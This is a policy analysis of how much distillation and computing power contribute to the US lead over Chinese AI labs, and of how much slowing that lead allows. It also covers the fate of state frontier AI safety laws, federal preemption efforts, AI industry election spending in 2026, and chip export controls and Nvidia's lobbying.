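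Distillation, or training on another model's answers, gives a follower much of the benefit of reinforcement learning and related techniques without the expensive search. In those techniques, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from those that succeed. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on them, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The experiment doesn't show how much distillation adds to a large model that is already close to the frontier.

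Anthropic claims that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and that Alibaba collected over 151 million of them. Moonshot, which Anthropic has also accused, attributes the gains of its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they do not show how much the Chinese models improved. As the industry body Frontier Model Forum points out, improvement also depends on how much computing power a company has to train on the messages it collects.

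ChinaTalk prefers the broader word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind someone to reduce wind resistance. Chinese labs can adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, read published research and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. Spies can steal secrets, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Blocking suspicious accounts would not stop this kind of drafting.

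### What computing power is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has estimated how much distillation is worth. As ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours describe the calculation, it has three steps:

1. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
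3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate that draws on DeepSeek's experiments.

This leaves the United States with a lead of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measured. The calculation assumes that both countries' labs turn computing power into capability equally well, and that results from small distilled models carry over to large ones. The match with Epoch is only weak confirmation, because the answer would be the same if computing power gave a smaller lead and distillation recovered less of it. If the true lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk's adjustment implies, either distillation recovers only four of the 13 months of lead from computing power, or computing power gives a lead of more than 13 months.

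IFP used different figures in an August 2026 report on automated AI research, putting the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months. Citing "a US industry estimate", it added that stopping distillation could lengthen the lead by about another seven months. That estimate deserves some caution because American AI companies want government help against distillation.

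The 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months, and each halving of American computing power would shorten the lead by the same amount. This fits 80,000 Hours' statement that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, since two doublings are worth 6.5 months. IFP's August figures imply a higher value of about 4.5 months per doubling, because without distillation a tenfold advantage (3.3 doublings) would be worth 15 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* values a tenfold advantage at one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling.

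If the United States cut its computing power, the lead it kept would depend on how much China could recover through distillation. That amount might stay fixed at 6.5 months, or it might be half of whatever lead computing power produces. The table counts each doubling of computing power as 3.25 months and assumes that Chinese computing power does not change.

| American advantage in computing power | Lead before distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
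|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |
| 2 times | 3.25 months | none | 1.6 months |

The lead never falls below zero in the third column because copying lets a lab catch up but not get ahead. The United States would keep a lead after one halving under either assumption. After two halvings, whether it kept a lead would depend on which assumption was right.

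The rule may also be inaccurate for large cuts in computing power. A company that lost half its computing power could cut less valuable work before its main training run, so the first halving might delay it by less than 3.25 months and later ones by more. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. Distillation complicates the rule further. IFP says a small model gains less from copying a large one, so extra chips would help Chinese labs both to train their own models and to copy American ones.

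If frontier progress speeds up, the same advantage in computing power gives a lead of fewer months, but each month contains more progress. If the government imposes a cap rather than a single cut, the lead can keep shrinking. When the cap holds American computing power constant while China's doubles, the lead shrinks by another 3.25 months, and it shrinks further with each later doubling.

### Limits on inputs and longer holds

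ChinaTalk applies this kind of reasoning to two ways of slowing down. In the first, the government limits how much computing power companies use or how much they use AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would erase much of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

This seems reasonable for a moderate cut in computing power. The effect of limiting automated research is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much automation speeds up progress. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggest that progress sped up with its Mythos models, but Epoch's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If Epoch is right, a limit would slow progress only a little now, but would slow it more as automation improved.

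Another problem with slowing development while selling the newest models is that Chinese labs could keep distilling those models until they caught up. They would lose this advantage only when they reached the frontier and had nothing better to copy. Limits on American inputs would therefore make it harder for China to overtake the United States than to catch up.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before release. Suppose distillation and other ways of learning from American models save Chinese labs six months, and American companies hold each model back for an extra six months. The Chinese labs would have to learn from models that are six months older. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap, including unreleased models, would probably stay the same and might even widen.

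But the visible gap would shrink at first. If Chinese models are seven months behind what American companies sell, holding back new American models for an extra six months would cut the gap to one month, until Chinese developers slowed down because they had no new models to copy. American companies could lose sales, although ChinaTalk does not think all the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies. Politicians who watched only public rankings might conclude that China had caught up.

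Delaying a model's public release for longer protects the US lead over China because it does not slow development, and ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. The delay gives testers more time to find dangerous capabilities before the public can use the model. But the company can still use the model to build its successor, so the delay does little to reduce the danger of losing control of AI during development. IFP also worries that a growing gap between what a company uses and what it sells could concentrate power in the company.

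### Whether distillation is already ending

ChinaTalk's argument for longer holds depends partly on Chinese labs still being able to distil new models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic claims early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI claims its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both companies are judging their own safeguards, and Anthropic also wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation.

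Some evidence from China fits the companies' claims. An unnamed source told Reuters that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind schedule, partly because of better safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters via The Business Times).

ChinaTalk describes ways around the safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its programming skills, because the customer still sees the code and the steps the model takes, and a Chinese lab can check the code by running it. Coding seems to be where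 Chinese labs have drawn most on American models, and where they are closest to the frontier.

If the safeguards work, the lead should grow towards the 13 months IFP calculates it would be without distillation. That would leave more room for limits on inputs. But it would weaken ChinaTalk's argument for longer holds, because Chinese labs would already be learning less from new American models.

New limits on China's access to computing power could also lengthen the lead. IFP's 16-fold figure includes the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and a Commerce Department rule has restricted those rentals since 19 November 2026. If the rule halved the labs' computing power, the American advantage would grow to 32-fold, which would mean a lead of 16.25 months before accounting for distillation. An unnamed source with knowledge of Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between major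 releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

Chinese chips may fill some of the gap. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; SI is the new official American term for AI), the consultant Paul Triolo says 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. He thinks the curbs will affect companies differently, since Zhipu and DeepSeek already work with Huawei while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres.

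### What could make the estimates wrong

Chinese labs might innovate faster on their own than these calculations assume. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, they lead research on making models efficient, and DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, an influential technique. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying Claude would make it hard to surpass. If other companies also stopped distilling, by choice or because safeguards prevented it, they might develop methods that American labs lack. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before restricting models.

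ChinaTalk finds this objection unconvincing. It cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect labs with few chips to discover better software faster than labs with many, which can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to the United States. But if American labs faced strict limits, they might not be free to use what they learned from China, and Ho's argument would be weaker.

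A lead might also be worth much more once AI can do most AI research. If automation tripled the speed of progress, a country that reached this point seven months before its rival would use those months to make as much progress as takes 21 months at today's pace. This is probably the best reason to think a few months matter. The timing of a pause therefore matters as much as its length, because the lead would be most valuable when companies might most need to slow down to keep control of their systems.

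Theft could make these estimates irrelevant. IFP says American companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Chinese labs with the stolen weights would have the American model itself. They would still need chips to run it and to train the next one, so the American advantage in computing power would not disappear. But a government that slowed its developers without securing their models could lose its lead even if it had planned the pause carefully.

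### How much slowing the estimates allow

The next table shows how long the United States could stop, or progress at half speed, before China caught up, if Chinese labs kept their present speed whatever American labs did. This is the worst case for restraint, barring theft or a Chinese acceleration.

| Estimate | Lead | Complete stop | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, as reported by NDTV | 4–7 months | 4–7 months | 8–14 months |
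| Epoch AI's average | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported by The Decoder | 8 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Epoch AI's average with ChinaTalk's two extra months | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| IFP's calculation without distillation, as reported by ChinaTalk | 13 months | 13 months | 26 months |

Even on the lowest of these estimates, the United States could stop for four months before China caught up. If it stopped for a year, China would catch up on every estimate except the last. If Chinese progress also fell to half its present speed, the United States could stop for twice as long on each estimate, or slow to half speed without losing any of its lead. Chinese labs would probably slow somewhat once they had less to copy, but none of the estimates measures how much.

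Most governments would want to keep some of their lead. A government with a seven-month lead that insisted on staying three months ahead could stop for only four months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states, and that they should keep this lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and on that view no estimate of the lead would justify slowing down.

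## State safety laws, federal preemption and election money

State legislators tried to restrain frontier AI before Congress did. The first serious attempt was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Its opponents argued that domestic safety rules would help China, and federal politicians later used the same argument when they tried to override state laws.

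### SB 1047

The bill would have made developers take precautions before training a large model. Under the text before the California Legislature, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and a way to shut the model down fully and promptly. Fortune (2024) reported that developers would also have had to limit any significant risks their safety tests found. According to Wiener's page on the California State Senate site, the Attorney General could have acted against a developer whose irresponsible behaviour caused severe harm or whose negligence created an imminent threat to the public. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

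SB 1047 applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, and to versions of them that someone had spent at least $10 million modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Developers needed shutdown controls only for models they ran themselves, so the requirement did not cover copies of open models that other people downloaded and ran.

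The political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk backed it. After Wiener amended it to meet some of the industry's criticisms, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener's office listed two former defence officials among the supporters: Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

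OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom against it. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told legislators that the bill would endanger the open-source models that small businesses rely on and "introduce regulatory fragmentation", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

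OpenAI (2024) set out its objections to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that a federal framework would "help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". He argued that federal agencies should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they have the expertise, and that the bill would slow innovation and push engineers out of California. He mentioned China once and America's lead several times, but did not estimate how much the bill would reduce that lead.

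Most of Kwon's letter is about which government should regulate. A federal law with the same duties would have met his point about expertise but taken just as much of a developer's time. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A company would have gained little by moving to Texas, because the bill covered anyone doing business in California. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, raised the more serious possibility that companies might not release their models in California. Kwon quoted her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published.

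Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and size rather than their use, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also worried that the bill could harm innovation in California, which he said had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected Kwon's view of who should regulate, writing that California had a role in addressing the national security risks of AI and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

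### The weaker laws that passed

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Like SB 1047, it selects models by size, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It is therefore hard to believe that the threshold was why he vetoed the earlier bill, even if, as he could reply, a crude threshold does less harm when the duties are light.

The duties are much lighter. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It requires no shutdown controls and nothing before training begins, and Wiener dropped a plan for independent audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

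New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to remove the ban, bring the text closer to SB 53 and cut the top fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois followed with its own frontier safety law, SB 315. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would instead have given developers some protection against lawsuits if they obtained voluntary certification from independent private organisations.

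Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI praised the New York law. Both companies already published safety frameworks, so such laws required little new work from them and bound competitors that might not otherwise publish one. That cannot fully explain their support, because the Assembly's analysts had said much the same about SB 1047. The main difference was probably legal risk. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue a developer over harm its model caused, whereas under SB 53 a developer is mainly liable for failing to publish required documents, report incidents or keep its own safety commitments.

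These later laws restrain very little. Hochul removed the one provision in the New York bill that could have kept a model off the market, and publishing a safety plan would barely shorten a seven-month lead over China. If competition with China were the real reason for opposing such laws, they should have met little resistance.

The White House still resisted a Republican bill in Utah. HB 286, proposed by state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety and child protection plans and to report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it unanimously. In February 2026, White House officials wrote to the state Senate majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and it did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican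 voters did not seem to hold the bill against Fiefia, who won 69.5% of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state senator.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike state rules can fight them one at a time or ask Washington to override them all. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, does both. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's case for a single national rule relies heavily on cost. Its chief economist counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Nearly all of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

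In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium in the Senate, argued that the United States could not beat China with 50 different standards. Republican governors and child-safety campaigners objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted with the majority once they knew they had lost. Even so, a Republican-controlled Senate rejected a measure that much of the industry wanted and that its sponsors said was necessary to win the AI race with China.

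Trump then tried to act without Congress. In November 2025 he wrote that China would easily catch up unless America had one federal standard. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his administration agreed in the same month to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A government worried mainly about its lead would probably have restricted chip sales before challenging state laws, unless it agreed with Sacks that winning means having the world run on American technology.

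The order had some effect even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before either case was decided. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the original law before Trump's order, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat that had already begun. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state law without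 Congress.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded on 4 June with a detailed discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, large developers would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

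Obernolte said the draft would keep the United States ahead in AI, and Trahan said it would let the country set the global standard. Neither named China in those statements. Opponents objected to the draft's effect on state power. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it turned a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the draft, warning that the industry would use the clause to get courts to strike down state measures.

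Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, set rules for businesses that use AI and make their own purchasing decisions. If Utah passed HB 286 in 2027, the original section 9(b) would block most of it, but not its child protection rules.

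On 19 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal rules would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Utah could keep HB 286 if it protected people better than the federal law. Someone would still have to decide what counts as better, and a company could argue in court that a state law requiring different paperwork does not offer more protection. Trahan also wants developers to disclose automated AI research and submit it to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues.

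A federal floor gives the industry much less than it wanted, because companies would still face different rules in different states. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler and Fiefia, who debated with him, did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that anything Congress passed would be comprehensive. The seat counts support their doubts. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. To override a veto, they would need 31 more votes in the House, if every member voted, and 11 more in the Senate.

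### Who paid for what

While Congress argued over preemption, both sides of the industry were spending on elections, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Meta focused on state politics through its own committees, such as the American Technology Excellence Project.

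Public First, the network behind Public First Action, wants stronger safeguards. Carson, the critic of the June draft, co-founded it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of Anthropic's money went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for policy advertisements, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

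Public First, which supports regulation, spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, compared with at least $54 million for its opponent, Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower total for AI super PACs, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, probably because it leaves out some state races and other spending. Public filings are also incomplete, since Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

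Sledge compared Federal Election Commission records with independent ratings of how close each race was. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it concerning Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge's sources thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said instead that money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates better known and shape their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

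### What the money bought

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores from Leading the Future; about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican, from two committees linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
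| Montana, House | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican, from Leading the Future's Republican arm | Flint lost |
| Florida's 25th District, House | More than $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, from Leading the Future, in the primaries | Moskowitz won |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary for the House | More than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee from a Public First committee | Foushee won |
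| California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| Florida, governor | More than $2 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican, from Leading the Future | Donalds won |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York but little change in policy, because the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost, so the race is weak evidence that money decides such contests. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

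The South Carolina result is more striking, because Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost despite $4.8 million in AI money, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". But Republicans did badly across the country, and politicians from both parties have lost with far more money behind them. One defeat is not enough evidence that AI money hurt Graham.

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won seats in Congress, compared with ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These figures mostly reflect which races each group chose, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say* (2026), White shows how to correct for this by counting competitive races separately. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite,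 but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

White's most quoted finding, from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), is that the side with crypto or AI backing had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. This is less useful for judging the AI networks' money than crypto's, because crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million in her title.

Donors may also have aims besides winning seats. A legislator who saw $8 million spent in New York may decide not to write the next RAISE Act. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, and takes only a few friendly senators. However, Leading the Future could not rely even on candidates it had helped. Donalds publicly supported state AI regulation, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

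### What voters wanted

Polls suggest that AI mattered to many voters but was the main issue for few. In the NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Both results can be right, since someone who voted mainly because of prices may still say that a planned data centre weighed heavily. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

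Two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. In 41 local ballot contests over data centres, opponents of development won 40.

But voters who reject a data centre do not necessarily want limits on frontier models. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Opponents' most common concern was the environment (28%), while 15% mentioned their quality of life and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry itself. Opponents were also more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Because this is a correlation based on what people intended to do, it cannot show how many votes the issue changed.

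Still, politicians act on what they believe voters want. NDTV Profit reported that Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expected members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. After the results came in, Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign", according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Trahan's revision two weeks later was consistent with his view.

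### Lobbying or fear of China

It is hard to tell whether lobbying explains these outcomes better than fear of China does, because companies lobby by talking about China. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence. Agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials regard as the problem, came up in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Interviews record what experts believe and cannot measure the industry's effect on any law. But if the experts are right, a company that persuades officials to think of AI as a race has already done much of its lobbying, and an official who then acts out of sincere fear of China is partly acting on the company's behalf.

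The most useful cases are those where the two explanations predict different things, such as HB 286. The bill would have meant some paperwork and possibly some lawsuits for developers, but it would hardly have slowed them down, so fear of losing the lead is a poor explanation for the letter calling it unfixable. A wish to spare companies a growing number of state laws is a better one, whether that wish came from lobbyists or from the administration's own dislike of regulation. Trump also allowed chip sales to China in the same month as his order, which is further evidence against fear of China as the main motive.

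The evidence on SB 1047 is thinner. The companies raised China but Newsom did not, and the former defence officials whom Wiener's office named supported the bill. Newsom accepted the same threshold a year later, so he more likely vetoed the bill because its duties were too heavy than for the reason he stressed. However, even without lobbying, he would have known that AI companies employ people and pay taxes in his state. Lofgren and Pelosi represented districts in or near Silicon Valley and may have opposed the bill for the same economic reason.

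Neither industry lobbying nor the argument about racing China explains the votes in Congress well. In July 2025 both supported the same side, which lost almost unanimously. The FRONTIER Act then moved further from what the industry wanted after an election in which Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. State officials defending their own powers mattered more in the July vote, and fear of voters probably mattered more in the changes to the Act.

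Lobbying better explains how strict the state laws are. Legislators in California and New York gave up shutdown controls, audits and a ban on dangerous releases, and the remaining requirements were close to what the leading companies already did. But the companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic supported SB 53 and funded allies of the people OpenAI's president was paying to defeat. Public First spent $15 million supporting a legislator whom Leading the Future wanted to punish for writing a law.

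## Chip exports to China and Nvidia's lobbying

AI companies that fought state safety laws could argue that regulation would help China. Nvidia has a harder case to make against export controls, because the controls are meant to hold China back. It argues that strict controls help China instead.

If the controls do slow Chinese developers, they could make restraint at home less risky. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving the computing power of Chinese labs would add about three months to the American lead. The United States could then slow its own developers by that much and still keep the lead it has now. This would work only if the controls stayed in place and the government wanted to use the extra time for safety.

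### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence and for which countries. It reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refuses them. It also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Under an end-use control, whether a chip needs a licence depends on what the buyer will do with it.

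BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, along with controls on the equipment for making them. Its stated aim was to stop China from building advanced weapons, speeding up military decisions and abusing human rights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*. The controls did not cover older kinds of chip.

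The 2022 rules relied partly on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. A manufacturer could lower that speed and keep most of the chip's computing performance. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, which measures a chip's performance relative to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen. BIS said the new rules concerned chips "critical for military advantage".

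In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was to limit China's ability to "indigenize" advanced technologies, or make them itself, according to RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned that large AI models could help develop cyber or chemical weapons. Safety campaigners worry about the same uses, but BIS cited them as a reason to slow China, not American companies.

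### From a ban to licensed sales

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia sold in China. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market afterwards fell from up to 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. The administration reversed course and cleared the H20 around the middle of the year, about six months before it cleared the stronger H200, as Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports.

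Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who estimated that China's AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, spent months lobbying for H200 sales and became close to Trump. Nvidia also lobbied Congress against the GAIN AI Act, a proposal by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones in buying AI chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to keep the measure out of the annual defence bill. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

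In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January, a rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half of what a company shipped to American customers, or use up production capacity those customers needed. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, which let the government collect a 25% tariff when they arrived there. According to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026), Nvidia consulted Alibaba and ByteDance, two likely buyers, about the proposed licence terms. It is unclear whether their views changed the final terms.

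The public did not learn how many licences BIS had granted until 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter.

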